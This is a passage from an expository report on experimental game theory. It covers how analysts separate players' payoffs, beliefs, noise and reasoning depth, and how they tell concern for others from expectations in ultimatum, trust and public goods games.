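The payments must be private, because a partner who knew about a bonus for joining would be more likely to join too, and B would rise. Aguirregabiria and Xie must also assume that people value the bonus in proportion to its size, even if they are averse to risk over the game's other payments. They suggest using something other than money, such as extra points towards a student's grade. Neither of the experiments they analysed included side payments. Side payments reveal only Bx, so the experimenter still has to vary the partner's payoffs to learn about B and x separately.

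### Using the partner's behaviour as the side payment

*Nonparametric Identification of Incomplete Information Discrete Games with Non-equilibrium Behaviors* (Xie, 2022) showed that an analyst does not need side payments if players have correct beliefs for at least one value of their own payoffs. In the joining game, each increase of 10 percentage points in B adds x/10 to the expected payoff of joining. If players correctly predict how often their partners join, changes in the partners' behaviour have the same effect as a side payment.

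Suppose players are used to a safe payment of 6 and predict their partners correctly in that case. The experimenter varies the partner's payoffs and finds that half of the players join when 60% of partners do. Then 0.6x = 6, so x = 10. This calculation requires only that errors are equally likely to favour either action, so it doesn't need λ or the logit formula. The shares of players who join at other partner frequencies then show how the errors are distributed. For example, when 80% of partners join, joining has an expected advantage of 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2.

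Once the analyst knows this distribution, Xie's method allows players' beliefs to be wrong for most other values of their own payoffs. To estimate payoffs and beliefs at those values, it needs beliefs to be correct for only two values of the partner's payoffs. Xie justifies this assumption by arguing that people and firms learn what to expect in familiar conditions. Xie also cites Goeree and Holt's experiments on ten types of games, in which people played close to equilibrium in one version of each game and departed from it when the payoffs changed. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because behaviour can match an equilibrium by accident. In the 80-cent matching pennies game, for example, choices would split evenly both in equilibrium and if people chose at random.

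Xie's assumption is simple to test. Suppose players whose own payoffs stay the same join equally often under two different arrangements for their partners. Whatever the distribution of errors, the players must expect the same payoff from joining in both cases, so they must hold the same belief about how often their partners join. If partners actually joined 70% of the time under one arrangement and 85% under the other, that belief was wrong in at least one case.

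Two such arrangements are hard to find. If raising the partner's safe payment always makes players less likely to join, no two safe payments will produce the same share of players joining. The experimenter would also have to change something else, such as the partner's value of success. Hoelzemann and colleagues point out that matching choice probabilities is difficult in real data because the analyst can only estimate them. They knew of no study that had applied this kind of test to actual data.

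With three or more players, the analyst may be able to recover the payoffs but not every belief. If a player's payoff depends on what two others do, being more optimistic about one and more pessimistic about the other can leave the expected payoff unchanged.

### Estimating utility and errors together

Hoelzemann and colleagues avoided the matching problem by using many games. They held a player's own prizes fixed and varied the opponent's. If the players are in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), the player's belief matches the opponent's actual choice frequency, so the player's responses trace out the distribution of errors. They could then repeat this with different prizes for the player. If errors have the same distribution in every game, as they assumed, QRE requires the results to agree, and a disagreement is evidence against QRE. Once the distribution of errors is known, the choices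 also reveal the utility of different amounts of money.

One hundred students at the University of Vienna, recruited in December 2022, each played 200 matching pennies games. One of each player's prizes varied between games, taking any of 20 values from 10 to 48, while the others stayed at 8 or 16. Participants kept the same role but faced opponents chosen at random from their group.

Most of these people can't have been level 1, because a level-1 player would have ignored the opponent's prize. Raising that prize changed average choices about as much as raising the player's own prize by the same amount. But participants had two hundred rounds of practice, so people might react less in a game they had never played.

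Hoelzemann and colleagues then tested whether each participant made quantal responses to opponents' actual play. When they assumed that utility equalled money and errors were logit, they rejected quantal response for 70% of participants. Relaxing either assumption reduced this to about 50%, and relaxing both reduced it to 30%. Much of the apparent evidence against quantal response therefore came from these two assumptions, which analysts usually add to it.

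The versions with a flexible error distribution were rejected less often, and they were also the best at predicting the choices of participants left out of the estimation. The drop in rejections alone is not enough to show that they are better, because a more flexible model always fits the same data at least as well. The test did have enough power to reject a model. In simulations with 200 choices, it rejected quantal response for nearly every level-1 player who faced level-2 opponents.

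When Hoelzemann and colleagues pooled everyone's choices, they rejected QRE under every set of assumptions. With 10,000 choices in each role, even a small departure from the model can lead to rejection, and the flexible versions still achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random choice. Similar departures may have gone undetected in Goeree and Holt's matching pennies data, which came from only 25 people per role.

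Very small and very large errors were more common than a logit model assumes, and moderate ones were less common. Participants also favoured whichever action appeared at the top of the screen, as if it were worth about €3 more. An analyst who assumed that errors average zero could have mistaken this bias for a real preference. Utility was roughly proportional to money up to about €40, so allowing for a more complicated utility function made little difference to the pooled results.

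### When one player has more options

An experimenter can also learn about payoffs without changing anyone's beliefs if one player has more actions than the other. Xie derived this result for the study of KFC and McDonald's opening hours. If the partner has two actions, the player's belief about the partner's choice is a single unknown probability. If the player has three actions, their choice frequencies give two equations, which the analyst can combine to eliminate that unknown.

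Suppose players in the joining game can also join halfway. This pays y if the partner joins and 3 if the partner stays out. Compared with the safe 6, the expected gains are:

$$G_{\text{full}}=Bx-6 \qquad\qquad G_{\text{half}}=B(y-3)-3$$

Moving the known payments to the left-hand side and dividing one equation by the other removes B:

$$\frac{G_{\text{full}}+6}{G_{\text{half}}+3}=\frac{x}{y-3}$$

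If choice frequencies show that joining fully has an expected gain of 2 and joining halfway a gain of 1, the left-hand side is 8/4 = 2. The analyst then knows that x is twice as large as y − 3, without knowing anything about B. For example, x could be 10 and y could be 8, with B = 0.8, or x could be 16 and y could be 11, with B = 0.5. Unlike the designs that vary the partner's payoffs, this design works for a level-1 player whose belief never changes. But it gives only the relation between x and y, and it still requires a known distribution of errors.

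The analyst can learn more if the other player's number of actions varies, as it does when a chain has more restaurants in some markets than in others. Where McDonald's has no restaurants, KFC doesn't have to predict what McDonald's will do, so its choices show how much it values staying open without competition. Comparing these markets with ones where McDonald's has a single restaurant gives the effect of competition multiplied by the probability KFC assigns to that restaurant being open. This product shows the direction of the effect and, since a probability can't exceed 1, its minimum size.

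In field data, this comparison can mislead because companies choose where to build restaurants. A market with more restaurants may also have more customers at night for reasons the analyst can't see. Xie dealt with this by assuming that markets fall into two hidden types and using a factor that affects the decision to build but not the later decision about opening hours. An experimenter can avoid the problem by assigning the number of actions at random.

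## Measuring beliefs and reasoning depth directly

The designs in the previous section infer beliefs from changes in people's choices, so they fail for a level-1 player, whose belief never changes. An analyst can instead ask players what they expect. If a player in the joining game has Bx = 8, then x = 10 if the player says the partner has an 80% chance of joining, and x = 16 if the player says 50%. These values are right only if players report their beliefs accurately and act on them.

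### Paying people to say what they expect

Researchers usually pay for accurate answers. A scoring rule bases the payment on the probability a player states and what the other player then does. The rule is incentive compatible if people earn the most, on average, by stating their true beliefs.

Let r be the stated probability that the partner will join. A quadratic scoring rule could pay 10 − 10(1 − r)² euros if the partner joins and 10 − 10r² euros if the partner stays out. For a player whose true belief is B, the expected payment is:

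$$10-10B(1-B)-10(r-B)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the answer, and it costs the player nothing if r = B. The table shows the payments for a player who believes the partner has an 80% chance of joining.

| Stated chance of joining | Payment if the partner joins | Payment if the partner stays out | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | €7.50 | €7.50 | €7.50 |
| 70% | €9.10 | €5.10 | €8.30 |
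| 80% | €9.60 | €3.60 | €8.40 |
| 100% | €10.00 | €0.00 | €8.00 |

Answering truthfully pays the most on average, but not by much. Saying 70% lowers the average payment by only 10 cents, yet it would change the analyst's estimate of x from 10 to 11.4. People who dislike risk also have a reason to move their answers towards 50%, which pays the same whatever happens. Someone whose utility is the square root of the payment would do best to say about 74%.

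*S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) avoided this second problem with a binarized scoring rule, which turns the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. A score of 8.40 might become an 84% chance. Everyone wants the highest chance of the prize, whatever their attitude to risk. Players might also use their stated beliefs as insurance, since someone who joins could overstate the chance that the partner stays out and so earn something if that happens. To prevent this, in each round the study paid participants for either the game or the stated belief, chosen at random.

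### Whether people act on what they say

Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, made it as easy as they could for people to act on their beliefs. In each of eight games with three actions per player, 100 students ranked the possible pairs of payoffs and estimated how many of ten opponents would choose each action. The students then chose their own action with both sets of answers still on the screen.

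Only 54% of the choices were best responses to the stated beliefs, compared with about a third if people had chosen at random. Allowing for risk aversion made no difference to the average. Using each person's own ranking of the payoffs, which could reflect concern for the other player, raised the figure to 57%. Alempaki and colleagues report rates of 54% to 67% in earlier studies, including Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008).

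Some of this is ordinary noise. People missed the best response less often when missing it would cost them more, as quantal response predicts. They also tended to avoid the best response when it could lead to the lowest payoff in the game. But the average miss cost £2 in expected payoff, in games where the highest payoff was £10.

The mismatch also had a pattern. On average, participants gave a 52% chance to the action that a level-1 opponent would choose. People who expect level-1 opponents should behave like level-2 players, but level 1 described their own choices better than level 2 did. Jin (2018), in *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, says that Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker also found most choices to be one step below the stated belief. Perhaps being asked for their beliefs makes people think about their opponents in a way they don't when choosing.

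If so, an analyst who uses stated beliefs could get the payoffs badly wrong. For example, the level-1 player with x = 16 treats the partner as equally likely to join or stay out, and joins 73% of the time. When asked what the partner will do, this player may realise that the partner faces the same decision, and answer 73%. The analyst would then calculate x as 8/0.73, or about 11, the same value they would get by assuming equilibrium.

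Stated beliefs are also unstable. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, asked people for their beliefs five times in the same game. The gap between a person's highest and lowest answers averaged 23 percentage points. In the joining game, an answer of 69% would put x at 11.6, while an answer of 92% would put it at 8.7. Averaging the answers would help if people held one belief and reported it carelessly. But if the belief itself fluctuates, choices will fluctuate with it, and an analyst who assumes a fixed belief will underestimate the player's precision.

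Some evidence suggests that beliefs themselves fluctuate. Wolff and Folli (2024) tested the idea that people form a belief by sampling from the possibilities they can think of, so an uncertain person may arrive at a different belief each time. When they made participants more uncertain, participants' choices contradicted their stated beliefs more often. An analyst should therefore record how sure people are and put less weight on beliefs they are unsure of.

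### When the question changes the answer

Asking about beliefs can change how people play. Jin cites experiments by Rutström and Wilcox (2009) and by Gächter and Renner (2010) in which paying people for their stated beliefs changed their choices, as well as three studies that found no such effect, one of them by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker. Alempaki and colleagues compared their participants with 94 students who played the same games without being asked any questions, and found no significant difference in how often the two groups followed level 1, level 2 or equilibrium.

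The effect of questioning players on their choices probably depends on the game, so an analyst can't rely on a finding of little or no effect in a different one. It is safer to leave some players unquestioned and compare their choices with everyone else's. The analyst can also ask only after people have chosen, but they may then state a belief that justifies what they did.

### Stated beliefs as a test of level-k

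If people reason as the level-k model assumes, they should say either that all of the opponent's actions are equally likely or that the opponent is certain to choose the action of a player one level below them. Goeree and García-Pola collected beliefs from 141 people in 13 games with three actions per player. Only 3.7% of the stated beliefs fit either description. The share was highest, at 22%, in a game where 90% of people chose the same action.

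The choices also fit the model poorly. In two of the games, the model predicts that every player at level 1 or above should choose the same action. In one game 58% of choices matched this prediction, and in the other 8% did.

QRE did no better on beliefs, because the average belief differed from the average choice in all 13 games. People usually expected others' choices to be more evenly spread than they were. In one game, 88% of people chose the most popular action, but on average they expected only 52% to do so. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that people treat others as much noisier than themselves. Still, 78% of stated beliefs implied the same best response as the opponents' actual play.

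Defenders of level-k can reply that the model describes how people play a game for the first time. Goeree and García-Pola's participants played each game for 7 or 15 rounds and saw their opponents' choices after every round, so they had good reason to revise their initial beliefs. The definition of a level-2 belief is also very strict. Someone who expects 80% of opponents to be at level 1 and the rest to choose at random reasons much as the cognitive hierarchy model describes, but doesn't hold a pure level-k belief.

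*Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona, 2017) offers some support for this reply. In one of its games, two players each pick a number from 1 to 14 and earn that many points. A player whose number is exactly 3 below the other's gets 100 more points, and both get 35 more if the numbers match. Someone who ignores the opponent picks 14, and successive steps of reasoning lead to 11, 8, 5 and 2.

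Fragiadakis and colleagues asked 81 people to predict the choices of 20 earlier players in 11 such games, with no feedback. Participants placed 20 boxes above the numbers and earned a point for each box that matched a real choice. The beliefs of 48% of participants had the structure that the cognitive hierarchy assumes, in which people who expect some players to reason a given number of steps also expect players at every lower step. Participants also tended to place their boxes in order from lower to higher steps, with each box at the same step as the last or at the next one up.

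These games make the steps of reasoning unusually easy to see. Also, the people making predictions didn't play, so nobody knows whether they would have acted on their beliefs. Together, the two experiments suggest that people imagine opponents at several depths when a game encourages it, but few hold the exact beliefs of the original level-k model, at least after some practice.

### Three people who always defect

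Even imperfect reports can distinguish between people whose choices are identical. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) studied the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players decide in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earned 25 points if both defected, and 32, 40 or 48 if both cooperated, depending on the version of the game. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another.

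In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so everyone above level 0 should defect, which would make their levels impossible to tell apart. Gill and Rosokha therefore asked 394 students to choose a plan for the whole repeated game from a list of ten, such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move. Each student played 25 repeated games this way, each with a new random partner. In the first and last games, the students also stated how likely others were to choose each plan. In the first game, they learned about this question only after choosing their own plan.

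A level-1 player believes that all ten plans are equally likely. When mutual cooperation paid 32, the best response to this belief was to always defect. One student chose this plan and was certain that everybody else would too, which fits level 2. Another made the same choice but expected half of the others to always defect and half to start by cooperating and punish each defection twice, a belief that fits neither level.

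These differences matter to an analyst who wants to know how much people value cooperation. Someone certain that their partner will always defect does best by defecting, however much they value mutual cooperation, so the analyst can learn nothing about that value from their choice. If a level-1 player always defects, the analyst can infer that they don't value mutual cooperation enough to risk their partner defecting.

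Gill and Rosokha classified people as level 1 or 2 if both their choice and their stated belief were close enough to what that level requires. They measured closeness by the share of the possible payoff that a person gave up, and allowed a loss of up to about 11% because this cutoff put the most people into exactly one level.

| | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
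| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Consistent with both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Consistent with neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Even using both beliefs and choices, the method assigned a single level to only about four in ten people. When Gill and Rosokha assigned people who fitted both level 1 and level 2 to the level their beliefs matched more closely, level 1 became the larger group in the first game, at 42% against 28%. Level 2 became more common with experience under both methods, but the share of people at each level depends heavily on how much error the analyst allows.

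The students also took an 11-question test in which they completed visual patterns. Among those with a single level, students who scored one standard deviation higher were 9 percentage points more likely to be level 2. These students were also 22 points more likely to be level 2 in the last game than in the first. But by then the students had watched 24 partners play, and someone who has met many defectors can expect defection without reasoning any further than before. The quadratic scoring rule may also have inflated the number of level-1 players, since it gave cautious people a reason to state nearly equal probabilities.

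### Watching what people look up

Researchers can also record which information people look at. In most sessions of their guessing-game experiment, Costa-Gomes and Crawford hid both players' limits and targets behind boxes on the screen. Participants could open the boxes as often as they liked, but only one at a time.

A level-1 player doesn't need to know the partner's target, but a level-2 player needs it, along with their own limits, to work out what a level-1 partner would guess. Costa-Gomes and Crawford assumed that people who need to combine the numbers in two boxes open them one after the other, because that is easier than remembering the numbers. The order in which people open boxes can then distinguish between people who make the same guess. In the game where a level-3 player and someone who rules out the partner's dominated guesses would both guess 122.5, the level-3 player starts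 by combining the partner's two limits, while the other player starts by combining their own limits with the partner's target.

The search records changed few of the classifications based on guesses alone. The number of level-1 players rose by two, and the number of level-2 players fell by three. Most people's searches alone did not clearly identify a type. The records are still a useful check, because two independent traces of the same reasoning are more convincing than one. Hiding the numbers seems to have had little effect on people's guesses, which did not differ significantly from those of the seventeen participants who could see the numbers throughout.

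Unopened boxes are easier to learn from than opened ones. People may open a box out of curiosity and ignore what they find, but a player who has never seen the partner's target can't have used it. Alempaki and colleagues cite several studies in which a fair number of people never looked at their opponent's payoffs. Changing the partner's payoffs, as in the previous section, can't shift the beliefs of such players, so an experimenter could use search records to identify in advance the players whose x that design will fail to measure. The records don't show what those players believe, so the analyst still has to ask them or assume a level-0 rule.

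### Can't think further, or sees no reason to

Someone who stops after two steps of reasoning may be unable to take a third, or may think that the other players won't. The level-k model assumes the second explanation, but both usually lead to the same choice. Kneeland's 2015 ring games can be used to count steps, and Jin adapted them to separate the two explanations.

In a ring game with three players, each player's payoff depends on their own action and one other player's: Ann's depends on Bob's action, Bob's on Charlie's, and Charlie's on Ann's. Charlie has one action that is best whatever Ann does. Bob can therefore work out his best action by predicting Charlie's, and Ann can work out hers by predicting Bob's response to Charlie.

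To count someone's steps of reasoning, the experimenter changes only Charlie's payoffs, so that a different action becomes best for him. A person who thinks one step ahead responds to the change only when playing as Charlie. A person who thinks two steps ahead also responds when playing as Bob, and one who thinks three steps ahead responds when playing as Ann as well. The assumption that people don't respond to payoff changes beyond their reasoning depth is another exclusion restriction, and it lets the analyst measure depth without assuming a particular level-0 rule. The method also assumes that people make the same choice whenever a problem looks the same to them, so it can misclassify anyone who chooses haphazardly.

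Suppose somebody chooses correctly in Bob's and Charlie's positions but not in Ann's. They may be unable to follow the chain as far as Charlie, or they may doubt that Bob will follow it. To tell these apart, Jin let Bob see Charlie's choice before making his own. Ann then has to trust only that Bob will pick the better option in front of him. If she still chooses wrongly, she probably can't follow the chain.

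Jin ran four-player versions with 184 students at Berkeley and analysed 179 of them. Each student played every position without feedback. In the games where everyone moved at once, about 97% chose correctly in the position with an obviously best action. The share fell to about 78% one position away, 55% two away and 40% three away.

| Level when everyone moves at once | Reached the limit of their ability | Held back by their beliefs | Other or unclear |
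|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 (50 people) | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| Level 3 (39 people) | 20 | 15 | 4 |

Jin concludes that more than half of the level-2 and level-3 players had reached their limit. This is true of the 77 players the test could classify, of whom 41 (53%) had reached it, but those 41 are only 46% of all 89. The true share could be higher, because watching Bob wait for Charlie's choice may help people see the connection. It could be lower, because the students had 60 seconds per game and some may have run short of time or attention. The students also took a short test of whether people check an intuitive answer before giving it. Level-2 players held back by their beliefs scored much better than those at their limit, which supports the distinction. At level 3 the difference was not significant.

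Both explanations therefore apply to many people, and they lead to different predictions when an analyst applies an estimated level in a new setting. Suppose the level-1 player with x = 16, who joins 73% of the time, now faces a partner known to be good at such games. If the player had simply doubted the partner's reasoning, B might rise to 0.73, the rate at which a level-1 partner with the same x joins, and the player would then join 95% of the time. A player who can't think any further would still join 73% of the time. An analyst who didn't know which explanation was right could mistake the rise to 95% for a greater desire to join.

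People adjust how many steps they reason to suit their opponents. In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, about half of the participants took at least one step of reasoning, whether they faced computers, ordinary opponents or graduate students. Those who did took more steps against opponents they had reason to think were more sophisticated. Jin cites an experiment by Gill and Prowse in which only people with higher cognitive ability responded to how able their opponents were, as one would expect if the others were already reasoning as many steps as they could.

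### Taking an estimated level to a new game

Alaoui and Penta's 2016 model treats even the limit on a person's reasoning depth as partly a choice. Thinking one more step takes effort, and people do so only if they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. They then play at the depth they have reached, or at a lower one if they think their opponent stopped sooner. Alaoui and Penta's experiments varied both the payoffs and what people believed about their opponents, and the results supported the model.

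If they are right, the level an analyst estimates from a game played for pocket money may be too low for a game with a month's pay at stake. The same effect would also complicate the private side payments described earlier, because a large enough payment might lead the player to think harder about the partner and so change B.

There is only weak evidence that a person's level carries over from one game to another. In 2015, Georganas, Healy and Weber compared people's levels in undercutting games, in which players gain by naming a slightly lower number than their opponent, and in two-person guessing games. They found no correlation between a person's levels in the two families of games. Levels were fairly consistent across the undercutting games but not across the guessing games. According to Jin, none of the study's cognitive tests predicted levels well, and people adjusted to stronger opponents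 only in the undercutting games.

Gill and Rosokha describe an experiment that may help explain this. Hyndman and colleagues divided people into those whose stated beliefs stayed at one level across games and those whose beliefs changed level. The stable group held level-1 beliefs, while the others tended to hold higher-level ones. Someone with level-1 beliefs treats the other player's actions as equally likely, which is possible in any game, whereas anticipating another person's reasoning is easier in some games than in others. A level-1 estimate may therefore carry over to other games better than a higher one.

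An analyst who moves to a different kind of game should measure depth again, but can keep an estimate of x if the outcome is worth the same to the player. For close variants of the same game, carrying over a model of the whole group may be enough. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, fitted four models to one undercutting game and used them to predict choices and beliefs in five very similar ones. The best predictions came from models in which players know that everyone makes mistakes and know that the others know it too.

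## Telling concern for others from expectations about others

An analyst who knows a player's belief B can infer x, the value of a successful joint venture, from the player's choices in the joining game. But part of that value may be the player's pleasure in what the partner earns. Generous or cooperative acts are generally hard to interpret, because a person may do the same thing because they care about someone else, because they expect something back, or by mistake.

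Economists who want to measure concern for others need a utility function that includes the other person's money. The best known comes from a 1999 paper by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If a player gets y and the other player gets z, then:

$$U=y-\alpha\max(z-y,\,0)-\beta\max(y-z,\,0)$$

Here α is how much the player minds each euro they are behind, and β is how much they mind each euro they are ahead. These symbols have different meanings from the α and β in earlier sections. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that β is at least 0 but below 1. A selfish player has α = β = 0.

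### One offer, two motives

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, here €10, with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split it as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

The responder doesn't have to predict anything. An offer of €4 leaves the responder €2 behind, so accepting is worth 4 − 2α, and a responder with α below 2 accepts. An offer of €2 is worth 2 − 6α, so only a responder with α below 1/3 accepts. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population using Experimental Decisions*, quote the values that Fehr and Schmidt thought typical: an α of 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for 30%, 1 for 30% and 4 for 10%. With these values, 90% of responders would accept €4 and 30% would accept €2.

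Suppose the proposer can offer €0, €2 or €4, and every responder refuses €0. The table compares a selfish proposer who knows the acceptance rates with a fair-minded one (β = 0.6) who is sure that the responder will accept anything.

| Offer | Selfish proposer's expected utility | Fair-minded proposer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 0 | 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4.0 |
| €2 | 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 | 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 |
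| €4 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 4.8 |

Both offer 40%, one because they are afraid of a refusal and the other because they don't want to be far ahead.

Adding a €5 offer would separate these two. The selfish proposer would stay at €4, since €5 is worth only 5 to them, while the fair-minded one would switch to €5. But this works only because the formula subtracts the same amount for every euro the proposer is ahead. If it instead subtracts 0.125 times the square of the gap, a fair-minded proposer gets 5.5 from offering €4 and 5 from offering €5, so they also stay at €4. The analyst therefore needs a way to tell the two apart that doesn't depend on which formula is assumed.

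### Taking away the chance to refuse

The dictator game is an ultimatum game in which the other player cannot reject the offer. A selfish proposer then has no reason to offer anything, so any gift should reflect either concern for the other person or a mistake.

Bellemare and colleagues ran both games in March 2004 with members of a Dutch internet panel chosen to represent the population. They analysed 377 ultimatum proposers and 260 dictators, each of whom divided €10. An equal split was not an option, so everyone had to offer either more or less than half.

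| Amount offered | Ultimatum proposers | Dictators |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% | 7.3% |
| €1.50 or €3 | 4.7% | 12.3% |
| €4.50 | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| €5.50 or more | 55.5% | 29.2% |

Fear of refusal raised offers, but four out of five dictators still gave at least €4.50, so most of the near-equal offers in the ultimatum game can't have come from fear alone. Because the comparison is between different people, we can tell how common each motive is but not which proposers had it.

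### Trust or generosity

In the investment game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995, two players have $10 each. The first can send any part of their $10 to the second, and the experimenter triples that amount. The second player can then return as much as they like. Experimenters often call the money sent "trust" and the money returned "reciprocity", but a generous person might send money without expecting any back, or return it without meaning to repay a favour.

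James Cox separated the motives with three games. One is the ordinary investment game. In another, the second player can't return anything, so the first player has no reason to send money except concern for the second. In the third, the first player makes no decision, and the experimenter gives both players the amounts that pairs in the ordinary game had after the first move. The second player can still hand money over but has no kind act to repay. Cox measured trust by how much more first players sent when the second player could return money, and reciprocity by how much more second players returned when the first player had chosen to send the money.

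The teaching site EconPort summarises Cox's 2004 paper, *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, in *Dictator Controls for Investment Game*. In the ordinary investment game, 26 of 32 first players sent money, including 13 who sent all $10. When second players could not return any money, 19 of 30 first players still sent some. In the ordinary game, 18 of 32 second players returned money, compared with 13 of 32 when no first player had chosen to send it. Cox compared the amounts and found evidence of both trust and reciprocity, in addition to considerable generosity.

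Fehr and Schmidt's formula also can't explain why 19 people sent money with no prospect of a return. Someone who sends s dollars ends up with 10 − s while the other player has 10 + 3s, so the sender loses s and falls behind by 4s. Nobody with that utility function would send anything. These people may have cared about the other player's gain, or about making the total larger, and not minded ending up with less.

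The estimate of trust has varied between experiments. *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (Cox, 2000) reports an earlier experiment in which first players sent an average of $6.00 in the ordinary game and $5.81 when nothing could come back, which is no evidence of trust. Second players returned an average of $7.17, compared with $5.10 when there was nothing to repay, and Cox attributed two thirds of the returned money to concern for the other player's payoff.

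Later replications found stronger evidence of trust than of reciprocity. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the three games online with participants in the United States. First players again sent less when second players could not return anything, but second players did not return significantly less when the first player had had no choice. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, had found the same pattern with another group of online workers.

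One possible reason is that second players also respond to inequality. A second player who receives $30 faces a partner with nothing, and may return money to narrow that gap, whoever caused it. *Trust and reciprocity* (Di Bartolomeo and Papa, 2015) did find evidence of reciprocity after accounting for the initial inequality. Still, returned money is weak evidence of gratitude.

### Asking what people would do in every case

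A public goods game shows the same ambiguity in a group. Suppose four people have 20 tokens each, and every token someone contributes pays 0.4 to each member. The contributor loses 0.6 on each token, after counting their own share of the return, while the group receives 1.6 in total. A selfish person contributes nothing, regardless of what the others do. Someone willing to match the others' contributions also contributes nothing if they expect the others to keep everything, so a contribution of zero may come from selfishness or from pessimism about the others.

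In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked each participant how much they would contribute to a public good at different levels of contribution by the others. Each answer takes the others' behaviour as given, so it doesn't depend on what the participant expects them to do. About a third of participants were free riders, who contributed nothing at any level. Half were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when others did.

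*What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that simple altruism does not fit these schedules, since someone who only wants others to have more money would contribute the same amount whatever the others contributed. Many people's concern for others seems to depend on how the others behave. A single number for how much a person cares would then leave out this dependence, which is the main thing the schedules show.

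An analyst who has a person's schedule can add beliefs back in. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) collected schedules and then had the same people play ten one-shot games, stating each time what they expected others to contribute. They classed 55% as conditional cooperators. If a conditional cooperator's contributions fall from one game to the next, the person may only have become more pessimistic about others, and the analyst can use the schedule to predict how far contributions should fall in that case. Without the schedule, an analyst might conclude that the person had stopped caring about others.

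### Cooperative people expect cooperation

Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2014), in *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, found that people's expectations about others are correlated with their concern for others. This report has so far treated the two as separate quantities. In the study, 160 students played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. If the first mover defects, both get 10 points. If the first mover cooperates, the second mover can cooperate, which gives both 14, or defect, which gives the second mover 17 and the first mover 7. Every student decided in both roles, starting with the second mover's choice, before learning which role would count.

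The second mover's choice depends only on what they want, since they know what the other player did. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, defecting is worth 17 − 10β and cooperating 14, so a second mover with β above 0.3 cooperates. The first mover also needs a belief b about the chance that the second mover will cooperate. Cooperating is the better choice if

$$b>\frac{3+10\alpha}{7+10\alpha}$$

A selfish first mover therefore cooperates only if b is above 43%, and one with α = 0.5 cooperates only if it is above 67%. If people who dislike being ahead also tend to dislike being behind, as Fehr and Schmidt thought likely, then people who cooperate as second movers should cooperate less often as first movers.

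The students did the opposite, and 72% of them made the same choice in both roles. To find out why, Blanco and colleagues asked 60 of the students, between their two decisions, how many of the nine others in the room would cooperate as second movers. Those who went on to cooperate as first movers expected 6.2 on average, and those who defected expected 2.7. Students who had cooperated as second movers also expected much more cooperation. 50 of the 60 made the first move that a purely selfish person with their beliefs would make.

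Another 60 students learned the true number of cooperators before making their first move, so they didn't have to guess it. Among students told the same number, those who had cooperated as second movers were still about 26 percentage points more likely to cooperate as first movers, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level. The link between the two choices seems to come mostly from beliefs about others, with some direct effect of what people want.

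An analyst who assumes that every first mover holds the same belief will attribute the whole difference between cooperators and defectors to how much they care about others, when most of it was a difference in what they expected. Asking people for their beliefs can help, but it also changed behaviour in this experiment. Of the first movers who were asked, 55% cooperated, compared with only 27.5% of the 40 students who got neither the question nor the information.

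### Estimating concern and expectations together

If beliefs and concern for others are related, the analyst has to estimate both at once. Bellemare and colleagues did this for the Dutch ultimatum players. They asked proposers how many people out of 100 would accept each of the eight possible offers, and asked 335 responders which offers they would accept. (Proposers gave different answers depending on whether the question was about acceptance or refusal, so the model assumes that their real beliefs lay in between.)

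Their utility function adds squared terms to Fehr and Schmidt's, so that the second euro of inequality can matter more or less than the first. Proposers choose with logit noise. If Q_j is the proposer's belief that the responder will accept offer j, v_j is the utility of the resulting split and μ is the size of the errors (1/λ), then:

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{Q_j v_j/\mu}}{\sum_k e^{Q_k v_k/\mu}}$$

This makes the study an estimate of social utility and quantal noise in bargaining, as well as of beliefs. Let C be the probability of the offer a proposer made, and S the probability of the beliefs they stated. Proposers differ in α, β and optimism, in ways the analyst can't see, so the likelihood averages over the joint distribution F of these traits:

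$$L=\int C(\alpha,\beta,Q)\;S(Q)\;dF(\alpha,\beta,Q)$$

Responders' decisions help identify α and β because they don't depend on Q. Letting the traits be correlated matters for the reason Blanco and colleagues found. Bellemare and colleagues report a strong link between optimism and dislike of being behind, but its direction is unclear because they describe it as negative while their table of estimates shows a positive 0.92.

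They then re-estimated the model, this time assuming that proposers knew the true acceptance rates. The next table shows why this assumption matters. It gives the expected earnings from four offers, first with the true rates and then with the beliefs that the model estimates for its reference group.

| Offer | True acceptance rate | Expected earnings | Estimated belief | Expected earnings | Proposers who chose it |
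|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1.50 | 15% | €1.28 | 31% | €2.64 | 0.5% |
| €3.00 | 32% | €2.24 | 42% | €2.93 | 4.2% |
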